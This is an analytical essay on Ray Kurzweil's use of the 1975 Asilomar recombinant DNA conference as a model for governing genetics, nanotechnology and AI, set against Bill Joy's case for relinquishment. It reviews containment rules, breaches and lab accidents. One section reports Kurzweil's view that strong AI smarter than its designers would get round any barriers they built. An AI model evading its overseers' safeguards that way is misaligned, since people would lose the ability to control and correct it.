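# Ray Kurzweil's use of the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model for governing genetics, nanotechnology and AI

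## Joy's call for relinquishment and the 1975 Asilomar conference

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to decide whether to resume certain gene-splicing experiments that biologists had voluntarily stopped the year before. They agreed on safety precautions, and the work went on. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the episode as evidence that people can manage a dangerous technology without giving it up. He was answering Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy had argued that research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, with artificial intelligence counted under robotics) could end in human extinction, and that some of it should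 stop.

Joy used the word relinquishment for deliberately giving up a line of research or a technology because it is too dangerous. In *The law of accelerating returns*, Kurzweil disagreed with Joy's prescription but said that he usually ends up defending Joy on whether such technologies could be built at all. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), a direct reply to Joy, he favoured ethical guidelines and oversight. In 2005 he applied the Asilomar precedent to genetics and nanotechnology, and said that his measures would be inadequate for strong AI, his term for AI at or above human level. He extended the precedent to AI only later.

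### Joy's argument

Joy's argument starts from self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered organism, robot or microscopic machine that can copy itself may go on multiplying after it escapes. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or takes down a service. In the GNR fields the damage would be physical. In genetic engineering, Joy mainly feared a man-made plague, whether released by an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's scenario in which artificial replicators out-compete natural bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days. In robotics, he expected computers by 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that it was only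 a small step from there to robots that make improved copies of themselves.

Joy's next premise was that a small group, or one person, with the right knowledge could do harm that had once required a government. To build a nuclear weapon, a state needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large plants. Joy thought GNR technologies would need no rare materials, guarded information or large plants, only knowledge that anyone could copy. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies rather than military laboratories were developing this knowledge, under commercial pressure and with no profit in publicising its dangers. The two premises leave little room for learning by trial and error, since one failure might be irreversible and many people could cause it.

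Joy then considers colonising space as a way out, but asks who would take responsibility for the people left behind. He gives more attention to defensive shields. He quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke's view that missile defence might protect particular places but could not cover a whole country. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objects that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He concludes that all GNR technologies are too powerful to shield against in the time available, and that the side effects of building shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

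The autoimmune objection is a real argument about nanotechnology, but Joy extends it to genetics and robotics in a couple of sentences, and this is the least developed part of the essay. He does not consider vaccines and antiviral drugs as shields, though they are also defences and do not obviously endanger what they protect.

Joy rules out shields and sees relinquishment as the only realistic course, which he defines as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He never lists the kinds, but he doesn't want to close down whole fields. He thinks golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, is probably a good thing if its developers take proper care. It is therefore hard to say how much research Joy would have stopped, and part of his disagreement with Kurzweil depends on this.

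Joy had his own precedent, the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, the Americans realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so the country was safer without them. States then codified relinquishment in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, though Joy does not discuss how well they have complied. He contrasts this success with the atomic bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose, a 1946 plan to place nuclear work under an international agency failed, and an arms race followed. Joy concluded that a technology should be given up before a race to develop it begins.

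Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would be harder to verify the more forbidden work resembled legitimate work, and that military and commercial GNR research are difficult to separate. Verification would require an inspection regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings, and people would lose some privacy and commercial secrecy. Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle on violators even if they faced serious personal consequences. These admissions somewhat weaken his precedent, because the United States gave up biological weapons but kept microbiology, whereas Joy was asking people to forgo knowledge with large peaceful markets.

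Joy never mentions Asilomar, although genetic engineering is one of his three fields and he recounts the history of the atomic bomb at length. Yet he might have welcomed what the biologists of the 1970s did when they halted promising experiments before anyone was hurt.

### The moratorium of 1974

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms and is usually then copied inside bacteria. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson traces the worry to 1971. His history is partly an insider's account, since he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students described the plans at a workshop on Long Island. On 28 June Robert Pollack,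 a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. If the hybrid got into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, it would be in a species that also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed putting the hybrid into bacteria.

Splicing soon became much easier. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which will join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids (small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a research conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter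 Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the matter. They also voted to publish their request.

The Academy turned to Berg, who brought a small group together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. Their letter appeared in *Science* in July over eleven names, among them Boyer, Cohen and James Watson. In it Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

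- building new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin production which they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that replicates on its own.

The letter's signatories asked scientists to put animal DNA into bacteria only after careful thought, and called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and it left most of molecular biology unaffected. Many scientists disliked it, but according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer,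 1995), everyone observed it.

### The conference and the NIH Guidelines

The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) puts the attendance at 150, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 representatives of the press and four attorneys. Three working groups brought proposals but disagreed on how cautious to be. The plasmid group wanted an elaborate classification of experiments. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, responded by calling for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions. Most of the animal virus group thought that existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough for the vast majority of experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted such work to wait for safer carriers of the DNA.

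Until the second afternoon, the discussion had mostly been about physical containment, such as cabinets, filters and closed rooms. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner then pressed for biological containment as well, which meant altering bacteria, plasmids and viruses so that they could not survive outside the laboratory and an escape would matter much less. The idea helped move the discussion forward. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had a design for a safer carrier on paper by morning.

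On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke about negligence, liability and the agencies that might step in. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up writing a statement, and on the last morning Brenner had the meeting vote on its core: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority supported it. The details caused far more trouble, and when Berg called a final vote on the whole statement, four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

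The Asilomar recommendations had no legal force. In June the organisers published them in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which urged scientists to use them as a guide until national bodies produced their own codes. In the United States, the new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted its provisional statement as interim rules. The committee then went through several drafts of its own guidelines. The July 1975 draft drew many letters of complaint, most saying it was too lax. After a public meeting in February 1976, Fredrickson released the NIH Guidelines on 23 June, sixteen months after the conference.

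The Guidelines bound NIH-funded researchers, who could lose their funding if they did not comply. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines to legislation partly because NIH could revise them more easily as the science changed. The Guidelines were also stricter than the rules agreed at Asilomar, which NIH described as "considerably less stringent and less detailed". For the next few years, most American work in the field was therefore done under stricter rules than the conference had recommended, which affects how much of what followed can be credited to Asilomar.

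### How the containment rules worked

Both sets of rules required stronger containment for experiments with greater estimated risk. Precautions were to start strict and be relaxed as evidence accumulated. For experiments in *E. coli*, the Guidelines specified a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3.

A P1 laboratory was an ordinary one with open benches and standard good practice. At P2, staff restricted access during experiments and used safety cabinets for procedures likely to produce a lot of spray. A P3 laboratory was a separate one with controlled entry and inward airflow, where staff did all work with open vessels in cabinets. A P4 laboratory was a sealed facility of the kind used for the most dangerous known germs, with air locks, exit showers, and treatment of waste and exhaust air.

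The biological levels take their name from K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human bowel. EK1 was K-12 itself, with existing plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacteria or the carriers genetically until only one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. EK3 was an EK2 system whose weakness researchers had also confirmed by tests in animals.

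At the EK2 survival rate of one in 100 million, if a worker accidentally swallowed 1,000 bacteria, about one bacterium would be expected to survive for every 100,000 such accidents. A litre of dense culture, though, holds roughly a trillion bacteria, of which about 10,000 would survive at the same rate. The risk therefore grew with volume, and both sets of rules postponed experiments with more than ten litres of culture where the recombinant DNA could make harmful products.

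Other work was off the table at any scale. The Guidelines deferred experiments with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, the deliberate cloning of genes for potent toxins, and any release of recombinant organisms into the environment. For permitted experiments, the required levels depended largely on where the foreign DNA came from. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all the DNA of an organism and clones the mixed fragments. Some of them were:

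| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants (no pathogen or toxin) | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Suppose that in January 1977 a laboratory wanted to do a shotgun experiment with DNA from an adult monkey. The experiment was not on the deferred list, but primate DNA carried the strictest requirements because a primate gene might function in the human body and primate tissue might harbour viruses that infect people. The rules allowed either P3 with EK3, which meant a less secure facility and a more thoroughly tested bacterium, or P4 with EK2, which meant the reverse. Singer reports that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for certification, so only the second option was available. The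 laboratory therefore needed one of the few P4 facilities and a certified EK2 system, such as the weakened strain χ1776 with an approved plasmid.

A laboratory could also lower the containment it needed by changing the experiment. Embryonic tissue is less likely to contain stray viruses, so P3 and EK2 were enough for monkey DNA taken from it. Once researchers had isolated a single clone, characterised it rigorously and shown that it was free of harmful genes, they could continue working with it at P2 and EK1. A shotgun experiment with bird DNA needed P3 and EK2, but if the researchers first purified a harmless fragment to at least 99 per cent, they could drop one step on either scale.

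These grades were less exact than they look. NIH knew of no case in which recombinant DNA had produced a hazardous agent, and said that confidence in the Guidelines rested essentially on scientists' judgment. The principal investigator first estimated the hazard and was mainly responsible for the safeguards. A committee at the university or institute certified the facilities, and NIH reviewers checked the hazard estimate when they considered the grant.

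All of this was protection against accidents. NIH said little about deliberate misuse, because nobody knew whether the technique could yield a weapon, but it quoted a July 1975 letter from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers. Baltimore had asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited making recombinant DNA for weapons, and the agency's general counsel answered that it did. The convention, a 1972 treaty that Joy later used as his example of relinquishment, thus already covered weapons made by gene splicing.

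## Kurzweil's argument for targeted limits

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, treats relinquishment as a matter of degree. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted people to give up all modern technology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben thought people already had enough technology and should stop there. Others would give up a single field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil rejects all of these but accepts what he calls fine-grained relinquishment, in which researchers give up specific practices while the field continues. He says that he and Joy both think technology will and should progress, and that the hardest issue is how finely to draw the limits.

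In his 2000 reply, Kurzweil called relinquishment Joy's most controversial recommendation. In 2005 he used almost the same sentence but named McKibben instead. The change is fair to Joy, who never asked for whole fields of research to be shut down.

The argument is spread over chapter 8 of the book. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress in GNR comes from hundreds of small steps in many separate projects, most of them harmless in themselves. Nanotechnology is simply where the general shrinking of technology leads, so there is no single programme to close. Only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop it.
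2. Even that would probably fail. Work would continue underground and tend towards destructive uses, because the responsible researchers who might have built defences would lack the tools.
3. A broad ban would also forfeit treatments for cancer and other diseases, and the means to reduce poverty. Any company or country that gave up technological progress would be committing economic suicide.
4. Narrow limits avoid these costs, since they rule out the most dangerous practices and leave useful and defensive research alone.
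5. Biologists showed in 1975 that a field can pause, set rules and resume safely.
6. Nanotechnologists can therefore do the same, provided that society also develops defensive technologies against people who ignore the rules.

Kurzweil never explicitly states the inference from step 5 to step 6. He introduces Asilomar just after saying that an existing set of nanotechnology guidelines was based on biotechnology guidelines, and leaves readers to conclude that an approach that worked before should work again.

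The first step is weaker than Kurzweil makes it sound. Halting all progress might well take a totalitarian state, but a country can stop one line of work without becoming totalitarian, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons. Kurzweil answers that nanotechnology can't be separated from miniaturisation in general. That is plausible for computer chips, but less so for machines that copy themselves in the wild, which he is willing to ban. The third step also weakens the fourth. If competition puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage, it will do the same to a laboratory that follows costly safety rules when its rivals do not.

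### What Kurzweil says about 1975

In a four-sentence passage on Asilomar, Kurzweil dates the start of gene-splicing to 1975 and says that Singer and Berg then proposed halting the technology while scientists dealt with the safety concerns. The apparent danger was that someone might put genes for poisons into germs that spread easily, such as the common cold. After a ten-month moratorium, participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines that included physical and biological containment and bans on particular types of experiment. Kurzweil's argument depends on his next two claims, that these guidelines "have been strictly followed" and that there have been no reported accidents "in the thirty-year history of the field".

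Some of the details are inaccurate. Boyer and Cohen were splicing genes by 1973. The eleven signatories of a letter published in July 1974 called for a moratorium, and Singer was not among them. Ten months is about right counting from the April 1974 meeting of Berg's group, but the conference took place only seven months after the letter was published.

Kurzweil makes a more important error when he says the moratorium covered "the technology"; it covered two types of experiment. The error weakens his own case, because the real moratorium was much closer to the fine-grained relinquishment he favors than the one he describes. He also writes as if there had been a single set of guidelines, so it is unclear whether he credits the thirty years of safety to the Asilomar recommendations or to the stricter NIH Guidelines that replaced them in the United States.

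### The Foresight guidelines

The rules that Kurzweil wants to support with this precedent come from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. He picks out four as the most important:

- Artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Developers should avoid letting a self-replicating manufacturing system evolve.
- Designs should limit proliferation and make any replicating system traceable.
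- Developers should, whenever possible, share the capability for molecular manufacturing only with responsible people who accept the guidelines. They need not restrict the end products.

The institute also proposed that replicators should need materials not found in nature, and that machines that make products should not be able to copy themselves. These ideas resemble the biological containment that Brenner urged at Asilomar.

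Another proposal is the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a replicator must obtain the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server each time. It does not store them or pass them on to its copies, so the operators can stop replication by withholding the instructions. Biology has no counterpart, since a bacterium carries its own DNA and can divide without outside instructions. Kurzweil concludes that nanotechnology can be safer than biotechnology in this respect, although nanobots (microscopic robots) could also be stronger and more intelligent than anything made of protein. He also imagines using the architecture inside the body, with a tiny computer in each cell supplying the DNA codes, so that doctors could shut off the unwanted cell division that causes cancer.

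Kurzweil would exempt probes sent to explore other planetary systems from the ban on replicators in nature. He would also exempt a planetary immune system, made of nanobots spread through the environment to destroy rogue replicators. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnologist, thought the defending nanobots would not need to replicate, because factories placed in advance could make them when a threat appeared. Kurzweil agrees for the early stages but expects that the defenders will eventually have to replicate on the spot. This is a large exception, since it would allow on a planetary scale what the first guideline forbids.

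### Defences against deliberate misuse

Kurzweil thinks the Foresight guidelines are likely to prevent accidents but would not stop a determined attacker. His example is the broadcast architecture. An attacker could modify a replicator so that it keeps the codes and passes them on. Designers could give the replicator too little memory to hold the full set, but the attacker could add memory. Designers could also encrypt the codes and make them expire, but people have easily broken similar protections on music files. Each protection works only against attacks up to a certain level of sophistication.

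He therefore relies mainly on defensive technologies. On a panel with Joy and McKibben in November 2001, he proposed a programme with a budget equal to those of the National Science Foundation and NIH, to match every dollar spent on new technology with one spent on protection from it (Kurzweil 2001, *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*). By 2005 he was asking for tens of billions of dollars a year, most of it at first for antiviral drugs and treatments. He also wanted a worldwide programme of random, confidential blood tests to give early warning of new pathogens.

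For nanotechnology, the main defence would be the planetary immune system, which Joy objects might attack the biosphere. Kurzweil replies that the existence of autoimmune diseases would not make anyone choose to live without an immune system, since a person without one would survive a few weeks at most. He adds that a technological immune system will develop anyway, through small responses to each new threat, as protection against computer viruses did.

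The reply works only if a ban would fail, which is the second step of Kurzweil's argument. People need immune systems because they can't get rid of germs, whereas Joy wanted to stop anyone from building the dangerous replicators. The comparison also leaves out scale, since an autoimmune disease harms one person, but a malfunctioning planetary immune system could harm everyone at once.

Kurzweil is franker about this in an imagined conversation at the end of the chapter. One speaker describes an attack in which malicious nanobots first spread thinly through the living world, at about one part in 10<sup>15</sup>, and then multiply everywhere at once, leaving about ninety minutes to respond. Growing from one part in 10<sup>15</sup> to the whole takes about fifty doublings, which over ninety minutes means one every 108 seconds. Ten minutes before the end, the nanobots would have consumed only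 about 2 per cent of their target. Kurzweil concludes that the defenders must already be in place. Another speaker, Charles Darwin, points out that defenders seeded through the biosphere would look like the first phase of the attack, and that a hacker could turn them into attackers. Kurzweil concedes the point and says only that people will have to be careful.

His case for defences is much stronger in genetics, since Joy's objection barely touches antiviral drugs.

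### Computer viruses and regulation

Before he used Asilomar, Kurzweil used the computer virus as a test case. It is also a self-replicating entity made by people, and some feared that it would destroy the networks it spread through. Yet programmers responded to each new virus, and in 2000 Kurzweil put the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He answers the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by arguing that this strengthens his case, because people would be less willing to release something lethal and would defend against it far more seriously.

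He may be right about the effort, but defenders against computer viruses usually learn from attacks that have already happened, which is acceptable when users can repair the damage. Kurzweil says in chapter 8 that people cannot rely on trial and error when human survival is at stake. He also became less confident about how well the defenders were doing. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told a committee of the US Congress that software defences had "remained a step ahead" of attacks. In the otherwise similar passage of the 2005 book, he wrote only that they had "responded quickly", and he allowed that defences in general might be a quick step behind. Even a short delay could be too long with a lethal, fast-spreading agent.

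Kurzweil's comparison of software with medicine also fits awkwardly with his use of Asilomar as a precedent. He says the software industry succeeded with no regulation and almost no certification of practitioners. In medicine, he argues, extensive regulation slows defenders at every step, while a bioterrorist does not have to submit inventions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He says new health technologies are delayed five to ten years by the approval process, and estimates that each year's delay in treatments for heart disease causes a million American deaths. Yet a few paragraphs later he cites biotechnology as the field where people followed strict rules and stayed safe, and he describes safety regulation as essentially fine-grained relinquishment.

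These positions can be reconciled, though Kurzweil doesn't do it himself. The NIH Guidelines told researchers how to contain experiments, whereas the FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale. Someone can consistently support containment rules and want faster drug approval. Containment rules also suit accidents, because the people most likely to cause one are mostly willing to follow rules. Attackers are not, so speed matters more against them. On this reading, Asilomar supports only Kurzweil's proposals for dealing with accidents, and his proposals for dealing with attackers depend on the computer-virus comparison.

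Kurzweil also writes that targeted, temporary moratoriums like that of the 1970s "may be needed from time to time", but he thinks they are unlikely to be necessary for nanotechnology. He gives no reason, though he notes that the ethical debate about nanotechnology began a couple of decades before its most dangerous applications. Perhaps he thought that rules agreed so early would make a pause unnecessary. But there is little to test such early rules against. The biologists at Asilomar were discussing experiments they already knew how to do, whereas Kurzweil admits that people in 2005 had only a general idea of what they would be defending against.

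Right after discussing Asilomar, Kurzweil turns to a moratorium he likes less, transplant surgeons' moratorium on putting animal organs into people. They had adopted it for fear of spreading animal viruses. He worries that it could delay organs for millions of dying patients, and mentions a proposal to replace it with guidelines. He evidently admires the 1975 pause because it was short and ended in rules that let the work continue.

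### Why strong AI was different

In 2005 Kurzweil did not extend any of this to strong AI. He ends his programme for managing GNR by writing that its measures "will be inadequate to deal with the danger from pathological R". The broadcast architecture works only because the replicators are unintelligent, and a system more intelligent than its designers would get round any barriers they built. He expected nanotechnology to protect people from engineered viruses and strong AI to protect them from nanotechnology, but he had no comparable defence against strong AI itself.

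He relies instead on markets and shared values. If AI develops in small steps in an open market, and customers have to accept each step, he thinks it will probably reflect widespread human values, especially as people merge with the technology. Meanwhile, he wants society to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity so that AI will reflect them. He acknowledges that this approach is vague.

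Markets punish products that visibly fail, but they are worse at catching faults that appear only once a system is powerful enough for them to matter. Kurzweil quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that developers of self-improving AI must "get it right the first time". Relying on market acceptance is a form of trial and error, which Kurzweil had already ruled out for dangers of this size.

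### How Asilomar entered the argument

Kurzweil added the Asilomar precedent late. It is absent from his 2000 reply to Joy, although he already had fine-grained relinquishment, the first Foresight guideline and the broadcast architecture, and he did not use it on the 2001 panel. In his 2003 testimony, he listed the same Foresight rules in nearly the same words as in 2005, but without the sentences on Asilomar or the remark that the rules were based on those for biotechnology. He had therefore reached his conclusion before he adopted the precedent. Without it, the 2005 argument would be roughly the same as in 2003, but would lack an example of scientists agreeing to restrict their own research and then resuming it.

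Kurzweil applied the precedent to AI in a 2014 Time article responding to warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. He wrote that the Asilomar guidelines, which the industry had since revised, had worked very well, with no significant problems, "accidental or intentional", in 39 years. In 2005 he had spoken only of accidents, and the 1970s rules were not designed to stop deliberate misuse. One idea he offered for AI was to define each program's mission clearly and build in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use, "similar to the Asilomar guidelines".

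Such safeguards might restrain people who want to misuse an AI system. But in 2005 Kurzweil had said that such barriers would not hold back strong AI itself. In 2014 he did not repeat that judgment or explain why he might have changed his mind. He still thought the most important protection was to improve human governance and social institutions.

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kurzweil declined to sign it. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, objected that the criterion was too vague and that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He preferred a "more tailored way" to address the risks but did not say what it was. As evidence that he took safety seriously, he mentioned his part in the 2017 Asilomar Conference on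 Beneficial AI, which produced a set of principles for AI research. His objection to the pause is consistent with his 2005 view that moratoriums should be well defined and targeted. The 1974 moratorium named particular experiments, and every laboratory is said to have observed it.

In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) says that the "successful" biotechnology guidelines of 1975 inspired the 2017 Asilomar conference, and that some of its principles have been very influential. But he also thinks it very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI capability usefully, because the idea behind general intelligence is so broad. He expects military powers to have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and perhaps neglect safety. These are serious obstacles to repeating what was done in 1975, when scientists could name the experiments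 they wanted to postpone. Kurzweil still makes the market argument, but now calls it "one hopeful argument".

His statements in 2025 were more general. When a questioner at a talk in Barcelona in March asked whether people might lose control of AI systems, he answered that the methods for dealing with problems grow more powerful as the problems multiply (*Ray Kurzweil*). In an interview that year, he cited the AI guidelines from Asilomar as a reason for optimism and favoured "sensible regulation", but when the host asked whether government should take on the role, he said he didn't really have an answer (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025). In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the threats were real and that people were taking them seriously (MIT SHASS, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, 2025). He does not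 appear to have taken a public position in 2026 on pausing or slowing AI.

### The joint op-ed of October 2005

In the year Kurzweil's book came out, he and Joy agreed that access to the genome of the 1918 influenza virus should be restricted. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US Department of Health and Human Services had put its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, a *New York Times* op-ed, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish". They compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction and argued that releasing it was more dangerous than publishing plans for an atomic bomb, because a virus needs no rare materials and could kill far more people.

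They suggested that scientists publish particular findings without the complete sequence, and perhaps share the sequence with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit the publication of such sequences, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological threats.

Both men made concessions. In 2000 Joy had thought shields against GNR technologies unworkable, but he now asked for a huge defensive programme. Kurzweil had just argued in his book that defenders controlled computer viruses because knowledge about them was widely available, and that attempts to restrict that knowledge would have made things worse. Yet he now wanted to restrict knowledge that defenders might use. His exception is narrow enough to count as fine-grained relinquishment, and it also fits Joy's definition of relinquishment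 as limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Kurzweil and Joy were closer on a specific danger than their general statements suggest. They still disagreed more broadly, and in a comment printed at the front of Kurzweil's book, Joy counted himself among those who differed from him on "the balance of promise and peril". They could write the op-ed without settling whether scientists should ever abandon a line of research, because they objected to publishing the genome, not to reconstructing the virus.

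## Whether the safety record supports Kurzweil

Kurzweil's mistakes about dates only slightly weaken his argument, which depends far more on his claims that scientists strictly followed the rules and that thirty years passed without a reported accident.

### Breaches of the rules

In a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan found no known violations of the voluntary moratorium and two known violations of the NIH Guidelines.

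Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had provisionally approved the plasmid in January, but the Guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. Ullrich heard about the approval second-hand and apparently didn't know that certification was a separate step. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

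The breach began by accident, but what happened next is less clear. According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March, after his head of department had spoken to NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. In May the laboratory directors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt. That attempt became public only on 30 September, when the reporter Nicholas Wade described it in *Science*. The Senate held hearings, but neither the university nor NIH took further action. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case doubted whether their investigators had found all the relevant facts.

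In October 1977, according to The Harvard Crimson, the Harvard historian of science Everett Mendelsohn said that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended totally on the scientists' self-regulation. Harvard soon had its own case, involving Charles Thomas of the medical school, who had sat on the committee that drafted the Guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund discovered through a freedom-of-information request that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. NIH held up his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout, although he had misled Harvard's biosafety committee about why NIH was delaying his money. Cook-Deegan regards the affair as a bureaucratic tangle rather than a violation.

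The other violation was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. He treated one in Israel and the other in Italy, without NIH's authorisation. He broke both the Guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects, and Cook-Deegan considers the breach of the human-subjects rules much more serious. Cline resigned as head of his department, and several of his grants were ended early. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to any relevant application for funding or approval.

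"Strictly followed" is therefore an overstatement, but not a gross one. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) credits biologists with four decades of successful self-regulation, and two known violations in the years of greatest controversy are broadly consistent with that. But a journalist exposed the San Francisco breach and an advocacy group raised the alarm about Harvard, so there may have been other violations that no outsider looked into.

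The Asilomar recommendations held for less time than Kurzweil implies. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by spring 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". This was one of his reasons for issuing the NIH Guidelines before his staff had finished the environmental impact statement that federal law arguably required.

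### Accidents, injuries and harm to the public

"No reported accidents" could mean that nothing went wrong in a laboratory, that nobody was hurt, or that the public came to no harm. On the available evidence, only the last is likely to be true.

NIH requires the institutions it funds to report mishaps involving recombinant DNA. The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident* (2022) examines such reports from 2004 to 2021 and identifies hundreds of accidents, most of which did not lead to infection. In 2010 a machine for decontaminating waste leaked at the University of California, Irvine, and may have exposed eight people to the SARS virus, though the machine had probably become hot enough to kill the virus. At the University of North Carolina, a mouse infected with SARS escaped under some equipment, and researchers cornered it with a broom.

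The best source of figures is Klotz (2019), *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”*. He obtained 123 reports made to NIH from 2004 to 2017. They cover 128 incidents, all in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the modern equivalent of P3. He attributes 86 to human error, often a needle prick or a spill. He also counts eleven infections that workers or institutions at first failed to detect or report, although The Intercept gives his total as eight. Some of the eleven are doubtful. For example, three workers had antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, but none had been ill, and their university did not believe they had been infected at work.

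These figures are probably too low. Klotz did not request the much more numerous reports from level 2 laboratories, and he describes past reporting to NIH as sporadic. In 2015 the University of Minnesota admitted failing to report four incidents, which it discovered only after a journalist asked about them. Lists of laboratory accidents are generally incomplete, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting.

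One of the reports predates Kurzweil's book. In November 2004 an institution told NIH that three researchers had fallen ill that year with confirmed or probable tularaemia, a bacterial disease that can cause pneumonia. The researchers thought they were working with a weakened vaccine strain, but their stock also contained a virulent natural strain. Taken literally, Kurzweil's statement was false when he published it. He may have had no way of knowing this, since Klotz had to use freedom-of-information law to get the reports.

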